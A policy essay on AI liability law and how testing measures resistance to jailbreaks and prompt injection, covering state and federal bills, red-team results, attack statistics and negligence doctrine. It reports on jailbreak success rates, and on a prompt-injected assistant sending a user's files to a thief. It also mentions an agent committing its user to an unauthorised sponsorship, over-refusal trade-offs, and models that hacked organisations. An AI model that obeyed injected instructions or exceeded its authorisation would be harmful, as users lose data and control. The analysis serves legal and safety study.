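Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in a lawsuit that it "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law). The law applies to AI of any size. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and reports that some developers had tried this defence.

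AB 316 is narrow because a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was at fault. In case A, the developer would blame the man rather than the chatbot, and AB 316 lets it do so. In case B, the developer could blame the thief but could not escape liability by saying that the assistant decided by itself to send the files. The statute helps claimants most when a model misbehaves unprompted and there is no human attacker to share the blame. It does not make anyone liable, so a claimant must still prove negligence or some other ground for compensation.

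### Federal orders and promises

Federal policy in 2026 relied largely on cooperation. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company that refuses access does not breach it. But the government has other means of pressure, and that same month it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for several weeks.

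On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord that AI executives had signed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

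Executive orders bind the federal agencies they instruct. A president cannot use one to impose a new duty on private companies unless Congress or the Constitution has given him that power. The accord has even less legal force because it is a moral commitment with no penalty for breaking it. However, a company that misleads customers about keeping it could still face legal consequences. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, along with state tort law, could be used to hold AI companies accountable. Those laws would penalize a company for breaking a promise to the public, but they would not require it to promise any particular level of testing.

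### Bills that would create duties or liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around October 1, after several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as making both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists three main provisions:

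1. An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
2. A developer is liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general can prosecute operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the Act.

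The second provision matters most for developers. Many leading models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, and their developers publish test results that show this. Such a developer could hardly deny knowing that its agent could hack, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The summary does not define "reasonable", so judges and juries might have to define it after the event, with criminal penalties at stake. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

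It is also unclear how careless a developer would have to be to be held liable. According to Roll Call, Hawley spoke of liability for "reckless design" when he announced his plans. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that only "should have known" about a risk may have been careless without being reckless, and American law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness as a crime. It would be hard to justify prosecuting someone for failing to foresee a new kind of jailbreak that experts had not foreseen either.

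The bill would probably apply to a developer whose weak safeguards let a user turn an agent into a hacking tool. It would not help the neighbour in case A, because nobody hacked anything. Case B is less clear, because the hacking law mainly covers unauthorised access to computers and the woman had authorised her assistant to open her files. A court would have to decide whether the thief's hidden instructions made that access unauthorised.

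Ohm instead urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make even a developer with excellent safeguards pay when someone got past them. He told the senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent can limit it.

The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in October, also focuses on victims. It would make it easier for third parties, such as the neighbour in case A, to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would bring AI systems under federal product liability rules.

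Other proposals are meant to prevent harm before it happens. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", such as a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon. Government testing would give officials their own evidence about safeguards, which neither California nor New York provides for.

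Senators have also discussed a duty of care that the commerce secretary would enforce. This would revive at the federal level the central idea of SB 1047, which California's attorney general would have enforced. The attorney general is elected and can act without the governor's permission, but the president can fire the commerce secretary, so a president who opposed regulation could leave the duty unenforced. The duty's effect would therefore depend largely on whether Congress also let injured people sue.

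In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testing could show how well safeguards resist manipulation. But much of the outline concerns the speed of development, and slowing development would not by itself make a released model harder to jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

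The disagreement in Congress only partly follows party lines. At the September hearing, Hawley argued that companies should answer for products they make recklessly, while most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

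### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. The dispute is over whether Congress should use this power and whether the president can achieve the same result without Congress.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he complained of "50 discordant" state standards. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is largely right about the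 president, who can have the Justice Department sue a state but cannot repeal its statutes. An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only under authority from Congress.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, was written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

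Supporters of preemption reasonably object to duplication, since a model released in one state is usually available in all of them and a company cannot easily train a separate version for each. National security and competition with China are also mainly federal concerns. But so far the states have avoided much of the conflict that supporters fear. New York rewrote its law to match California's. The remaining differences, such as whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, are hardly a serious obstacle for companies with revenues above $500 million, which can meet the shorter deadline.

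Opponents worry that Congress would remove the states' rules without putting anything as strong in their place. Regular audits might be stronger than SB 53, which requires none, if the auditors could test safeguards and act on what they found. The case for replacing state law with a federal standard therefore depends on what the standard requires. Both state laws already let officials accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is roughly as strict or stricter, although Davis Polk notes that no such federal standard exists yet.

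The wording of any preemption clause would matter more to the neighbour and the woman than whether SB 53 survives. Their claims for compensation rest on negligence and product liability, which are mostly state law. A freeze on state statutes about AI development might not affect those claims, but a broader clause could block them or override AB 316. If Congress overrode state tort law without creating a federal right to sue, a developer could owe duties to the government but none to the people its models had helped to harm.

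By early December Congress had neither preempted state laws nor enacted any of the proposed duties, and New York's law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

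## What can testing show about a model's resistance to manipulation?

One successful attack proves that someone can get past a safeguard, but even a thousand failed attacks are much weaker evidence that no one can, because the next one may work. This limitation affects any duty to test, whether the law requires state-of-the-art methods, as Article 55 does, or lets developers choose their own, as California and New York do.

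### The parts of a testing programme

Automated testing is the cheapest method. A program sends the model thousands of attacks, and another model usually scores the answers. The developer can repeat the test exactly to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had devised to jailbreak the company's earlier models. A fixed set mainly measures resistance to known attacks. To test for broader resistance, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a model whose output it had not used in training. It also ran a separate test with attackers that adjust to the model's answers. Both tests left out the filters around the released product, so they probably understate how hard the product is to jailbreak.

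A fixed set of attacks can also make a new model look more resistant than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But older models naturally do worse on attacks designed to beat them, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card.

Human experts can find weaknesses that nobody has catalogued. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a team that looks for them. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. But expert time is scarce, and the results depend on who the experts are and which harms they think to ask about.

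Bug bounties pay outsiders who report weaknesses. They attract people with more varied ideas than a company's own staff, and they can continue after a model's release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If finding a good one takes a skilled person 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Someone who could sell the jailbreak for more might not report it, so Anthropic also pays contractors to watch black markets. People also look for what the bounty covers, and this one would have paid nothing for the jailbreak in case A, which helped a man injure his neighbour.

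Outside evaluators have no stake in releasing the model, but they need the developer's cooperation. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that expects a bad result could refuse to share its model.

Monitoring after release is the only method that observes real attackers. Anthropic runs filters while people use its models, and more powerful filters afterwards, when speed matters less. These can reveal a jailbreak that every tester missed, though perhaps only after someone has used it, and they don't catch misuse that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic planned for such failures, expecting that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons help would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

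### How long it takes to break a model

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The forbidden information they obtained with these jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

The effort required had risen sharply, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a publicly known weakness, and the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. But the comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended categories of harm. The institute usually found it much easier to get models to answer other kinds of harmful request, and models answered some of them without any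 jailbreak. The effort also varies between companies. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's testing team, gives figures for new models ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Anthropic ran a public challenge that asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of its filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic warns that the filters it later released may have been weaker, because they were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests.

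In 2026 testers got very different results on the same model. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak.

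FAR.AI set out to measure resistance to attacks that almost anyone could assemble. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They tested each of four models against 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

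| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which may be why it found no weaknesses, although the institute had found some. OpenAI's fixes before launch may also have contributed to this result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes a clean result as "not a certificate of safety".

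### The statistics of a clean test

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. When every attack fails, statisticians usually take the highest plausible success rate to be the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, so after 1,000 failed attacks the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

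Even a low success rate can be unsafe because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a rate of 0.3 percent, that chance is 3 percent for ten attempts, 26 percent for a hundred and 95 percent for a thousand. To show that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure of its safeguards.

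FAR.AI's components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If its 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of these, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without the test finding one.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that real attackers choose their attacks the way the testers did. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 percent of those that experts assembled from the same components. A limit calculated from random attacks therefore does not hold for an expert. The random attacks were still useful for finding weak spots, because the experts mostly succeeded in the same areas, only more often.

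Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.3 percent chance of success and learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by a tenth of its current value. After 50 attempts, he has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 14 percent if he learned nothing. The rate of improvement is invented, but the effect is real. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Nearly all the fixed attacks failed, and adaptive ones accounted for most of the successes.

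Sometimes the simple formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection worked 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99 percent in a hundred. The actual figures were 34 and 63 percent.

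The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Imagine ten tasks, nine of which no attack can disrupt, while attacks on the tenth work half the time. The average success rate is 5 percent. After a hundred attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the tenth, so he has succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks, rather than the 99 percent expected if every attempt on every task had a 5 percent chance. But an attacker who can choose his task will choose the tenth. An average over many tasks can therefore hide the weakness that leads to an injury, and a regulator would learn more from separate results for each kind of harm and for different numbers of attempts.

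### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Someone planning a complicated crime may need a jailbreak that keeps working for weeks. Anthropic's safeguards against giving help with weapons rely on this, because a long series of suspicious requests gives a company time to notice. The man in case A may have needed only one or two answers, so safeguards that work well against a would-be bomb maker could be nearly useless against him.

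The thief in case B also needs to succeed only once, when the woman's assistant reads his email. He usually has fewer chances than a jailbreaker to try again on the same victim, and he may not see how the assistant responded. But he can buy the same assistant and practise on it, then send the message to thousands of people. Watching for suspicious users helps less here, because the files leak through the victim's own account.

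Resistance to prompt injection has improved. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that success rates were declining. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of injected instructions that failed rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. If the thief's message succeeded the remaining 0.21 percent of the time, sending it to 10,000 users would still produce about 21 victims.

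Gray Swan also tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, which covered coding, general use of software tools and control of a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's internal rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would have been about 3 percent. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but they show why a success rate means little unless the developer also discloses which attacks it used.

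### Open-weight models

Anyone can strip out an open-weight model's refusals, so testing the published version is a poor guide to what criminals can do with it. A more useful test is to remove the refusals first and then measure what harm the model can help with. If it can help with very little, weak safeguards may not matter much. Developers can also try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, though the AI Security Institute considers the evidence for this approach preliminary.

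Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. In a later comparison, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay some misuse by only a few months. The delay can still help if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software.

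### What stricter safeguards cost

A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Developers instead choose how many harmful requests to let through and how many legitimate ones to block. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a dangerous dose, and the model often cannot distinguish them.

Anthropic measured this trade-off when it retrained its filters on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but the filters' error rate on a set of harmless advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent. Anthropic similarly reports that its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

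Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose ten sessions in a million are malicious and a filter interrupts 5 percent of all sessions. Even if it catches all ten, 49,990 of the 50,000 sessions it interrupts are innocent. At launch, Claude Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

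These false alarms can make the public less safe. A hospital's security team may need to know how an attack works to stop it, and a vaccine researcher may ask questions that resemble a weapon maker's. Anthropic lets such organisations apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This helps established institutions more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

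Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that greater security will always make a model less useful, but legislators should allow for cases where it does.

### What the law can ask for

No developer could comply with a duty to make manipulation impossible. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested, and even if a model were unbreakable, testing could not prove it. Such a duty would in effect ban the release of capable models or impose strict liability.

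Developers can meet a duty to make manipulation costly, and others can check whether they have. FAR.AI's estimates of that cost varied more than a hundredfold between models on sale in the same month. The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, which a law can influence.

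To be enforceable, the duty would have to specify who must find manipulation difficult, and for what kind of harm. An attack that takes an expert seven hours could take a novice months, but a criminal group can hire the expert. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, it also becomes easy for everyone else to copy. Developers would therefore have to keep watching for new attacks and fixing them after release. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

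Even a modest obstacle might have protected the neighbour in case A, if the man had acted on impulse and given up after ten minutes of refusals. But he might have opened a different chatbot instead. Making one model harder to manipulate does much less good if a similarly capable one is still easy to manipulate, so the duty would work best if it applied to every developer whose model could have given him the same help.

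## How would a court decide whether a developer's testing was reasonable?

No amount of testing can prove that a model will resist every attack, so a court hearing a negligence claim has to decide how much testing was enough. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the instruction that California judges give jurors, who must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction contains no formula or list of required precautions. In practice, the two sides would argue about what else the developer could have done, what it would have cost, and whether it would have prevented the injury.

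### The Hand formula

The best-known way of organising that argument comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

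*B* < *P* × *L*

Judge Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose a developer could test its model for another month before release, at a cost of $2 million. Finding and fixing weaknesses during that month would reduce the chance of a $500 million harm from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The expected harm would fall from $5 million to $2 million, a benefit of $3 million. Because the extra testing costs less than that, a developer that skips it is careless under the formula. The benefit includes only the 0.6 percentage points of risk that the testing removes, because the other 0.4 would remain.

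A second month of testing might also cost $2 million but only cut the chance of disaster from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, which is worth $1 million. A reasonable developer would skip it and release the model. If the disaster then happened, its victims could not win by arguing that the developer should have tested for another month, even though it had knowingly left a 1-in-250 chance of disaster.

All of these numbers are open to dispute. The developer's accounts would show what it pays staff, outside testers and computing suppliers, but the delay may cost far more. The developer would want to count all the sales it loses in a month. The victim's lawyer would reply that many of those customers would buy from a competitor, so society loses much less than the developer.

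The probability of harm is even harder to estimate. Tests can show how often attacks succeed and how hard they are to find, but not how many people will try them, what those people will do with the answers, or whether they could have got the same help elsewhere. The developer also cannot know how much risk another month of testing would remove until it has done that testing.

Courts routinely put a dollar value on injuries, but the loss from a catastrophe that has never happened is harder to estimate because there are no past cases to draw on. The result also depends on whose losses the court counts. In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, a $2 million precaution seems excessive if the court counts only the neighbour's broken arm. But if the precaution would spare fifteen people injuries worth $200,000 each, it would prevent $3 million in losses, and leaving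 it out is careless towards all fifteen.

Small disagreements about the risk can reverse the result, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster precisely enough to settle them. If the first month of testing cut the risk to 0.7 percent instead of 0.4, the testing would be worth only $1.5 million and the developer would win.

Wright found that Hand mentioned his formula in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949 but never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Even in *Carroll Towing* he put no numbers into it. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that attempts to do so, if useful at all, serve "only to center attention" on whichever factor decides the case. Wright argues that courts instead apply standards of justice that reflect the parties' rights and relationships. That view may help the neighbour, since he gained nothing from the chatbot and never agreed to any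 risk, which makes the developer's savings a poor reason for him to bear the injury.

### What other developers do

Because the numbers are so uncertain, much of the evidence is likely to be about common practice. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), also by Hand. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast lost them in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say that it had followed common practice. Hand rejected this defence because a reliable set cost little. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" (quoted in Whitney, *Economics 319*).

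So if every developer tests too little, they may all be negligent. A claimant has an easier case when at least one company does better, as with the radios. FAR.AI's tests, for example, found universal jailbreaks in some models but none in others on sale at the same time. Someone injured by a person who had help from the least protected model could argue that stronger safeguards were plainly available. Its developer might answer that those safeguards would have blocked too many innocent users, and the jury would have to decide whether that was true.

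If no company has adopted a precaution, the claimant needs an expert to show that it existed and was affordable. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques but need not apply cutting-edge research that is not yet well established. This standard is less demanding than the EU's Code of Practice, which expects its signatories to go beyond best practice. Much of the argument in court would be about when a new attack method became well established, which in this field can take months rather than years.

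Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that the norms of AI are too young for courts to rely on existing tort law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes this. Frazier is right that custom is a poor guide in a young industry, but courts can find a precaution necessary before it becomes customary. Judge Learned Hand did so in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when he held a tugboat owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios. Courts can apply the same reasoning to a cheap and effective AI safeguard.

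As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence, but a developer that follows them can still be found negligent.

### Experts, policies, standards and statutes

Jurors will need experts to explain the evidence about testing, and independent experts may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. Testers also depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against a developer. A claimant could therefore obtain every relevant document but find no expert able and willing to explain them.

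A company's own safety policy can help either side. Courts usually let jurors see such policies but don't treat them as the legal standard, since companies would otherwise face less legal risk by having no policy. If a developer cut short the testing it had promised, jurors could reasonably infer that it knew more was needed, though the developer could still argue that it had done enough.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine shows how evidence about testing can come up in court, though nobody attacked the model in that case. Raine, a teenager, died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. According to the complaint, OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had done "thorough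 testing", including tests related to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. To choose between these accounts, a jury would need to know what the company left out and whether longer testing would have revealed the chatbot's alleged behaviour.

Technical standards could make such disputes easier to settle, but the current ones are vague. Choi notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad principles such as safety and resilience but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer can comply with a standard like that without proving much about its safeguards.

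Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a statute can prove carelessness, but generally only if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53 might face this argument after a mass-casualty attack. The neighbour could hardly make the same argument, because SB 53 is about catastrophes.

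### How "reasonable" data security got its meaning

The closest precedent is data security, where companies also face attackers who keep changing their methods. Since the early 2000s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices against companies with weak security. Most of these companies settled, so courts rarely ruled on what the law required. But each complaint listed specific failings, such as obvious passwords or unencrypted card numbers, which other companies could read as warnings. The FTC also published guidance for businesses. Choi notes that it has more recently begun listing the worst security practices, and he wants similar lists for AI development. People who disagree about the best way to test a model may still agree that releasing it with a well-known jailbreak unfixed is careless.

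The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the card details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card details as readable text, used easily guessed passwords and failed to install adequate firewalls. Wyndham argued that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what it expected of them. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It said the legal test weighs costs and benefits, including the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security, much like the Hand formula. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham could not easily claim that its own was, after three breaches. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security had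 been unreasonable.

The FTC did worse against LabMD, a small medical laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court assumed that careless security could be an unfair practice but threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme included a particular measure, and a judge would have to punish the company for omitting something the order never specified.

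These decisions are compatible because *Wyndham* lets an agency judge a company's past conduct by a general standard, while *LabMD* prevents it from turning that standard into an order with penalties for disobedience. A court could likewise make a developer pay damages for unreasonable testing even without a published list of required tests. An order about the developer's future conduct would have to be more precise and might specify the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and who should carry them out. After *LabMD*, the FTC began writing more detailed orders.

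The comparison helps less in hard cases. Encrypting card numbers is a cheap and well-understood remedy, but no one has an equivalent for jailbreaks. The FTC also had years to build up its complaints, without having to wait for victims to sue. The first successful negligence claims against AI developers are therefore likely to involve basic failures, such as doing no adversarial testing or taking no action for months after someone reported a serious weakness.

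### Examining the engineers or the model

Choi wants courts to examine the people who build AI. He argues that product liability, which focuses on the product, and rules based on computing power both let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Under his approach, a court would ask who chose the attacks to test, who read the results and who approved the release. This suits manipulation cases well because some jailbreaks get past even careful developers, so a successful jailbreak is weak evidence that the staff were careless.

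Choi's suggestion about the standard of care is less convincing. Software experts have never agreed on what counts as reasonable development, and he thinks AI developers might be better judged as doctors are, by the customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school is not negligent merely because most doctors reject it. Choi argues that fast-changing practices need similar latitude, and that experts would at least have to say in court what the custom is. But this would abandon the rule in *The T. J. Hooper* in an industry where a few competitors set the custom. Medical customs also developed in a profession that owes duties to its patients, whereas the developer has no such relationship with the neighbour.

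Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers the ordinary standard because it is general enough to cover models that a company uses only internally, models that are stolen and models whose parameters anyone can download. But he would excuse some claimants from proving exactly what the developer did wrong. Courts already do this when the accident itself suggests carelessness, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

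Ramakrishnan's main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. The doctrine is harder to apply to jailbreaks. If a model explains how to hurt someone as soon as a user asks, the answer itself suggests poor testing. The same answer is very weak evidence if an expert needed hours of work and a new technique to get it, since such attacks have worked even on well-defended models. The doctrine would therefore help the neighbour most if the man's jailbreak was easy or already well known.

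In case B, a thief's email tricked a woman's AI assistant into sending him her files. Sending private files to a stranger because he asked by email looks like a malfunction, but negligence law may not cover the loss of copied files. Ramakrishnan would partly fill this gap with a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did the same. But a human secretary deceived in the same way would have committed neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. Another version of his proposal fits the woman's case better, because it would base the duty on what people clearly expect of a safe product.

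In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers of systems that carry out tasks on their own, with four parts: constraint verification, epistemic transparency, runtime grounding and forensic logging. Yao would have courts use the log of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. *Operational Agency* similarly treats a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took.

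This gives a court something concrete to check, because the log would record whether the assistant in case B asked the woman to confirm before it sent private files to a new address. If it had asked, she could have stopped the theft. Asking for confirmation would be much less useful in case A, because the man wanted the help and would have confirmed anything. Yao leaves cases where a person uses AI purely as a tool to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings. A standard for agents therefore cannot replace a judgment about how hard the developer should have tried to find jailbreaks.

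### Should careful developers pay too?

Some scholars think courts should not require proof of carelessness. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI is similar to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Henson (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, partly because AI's creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

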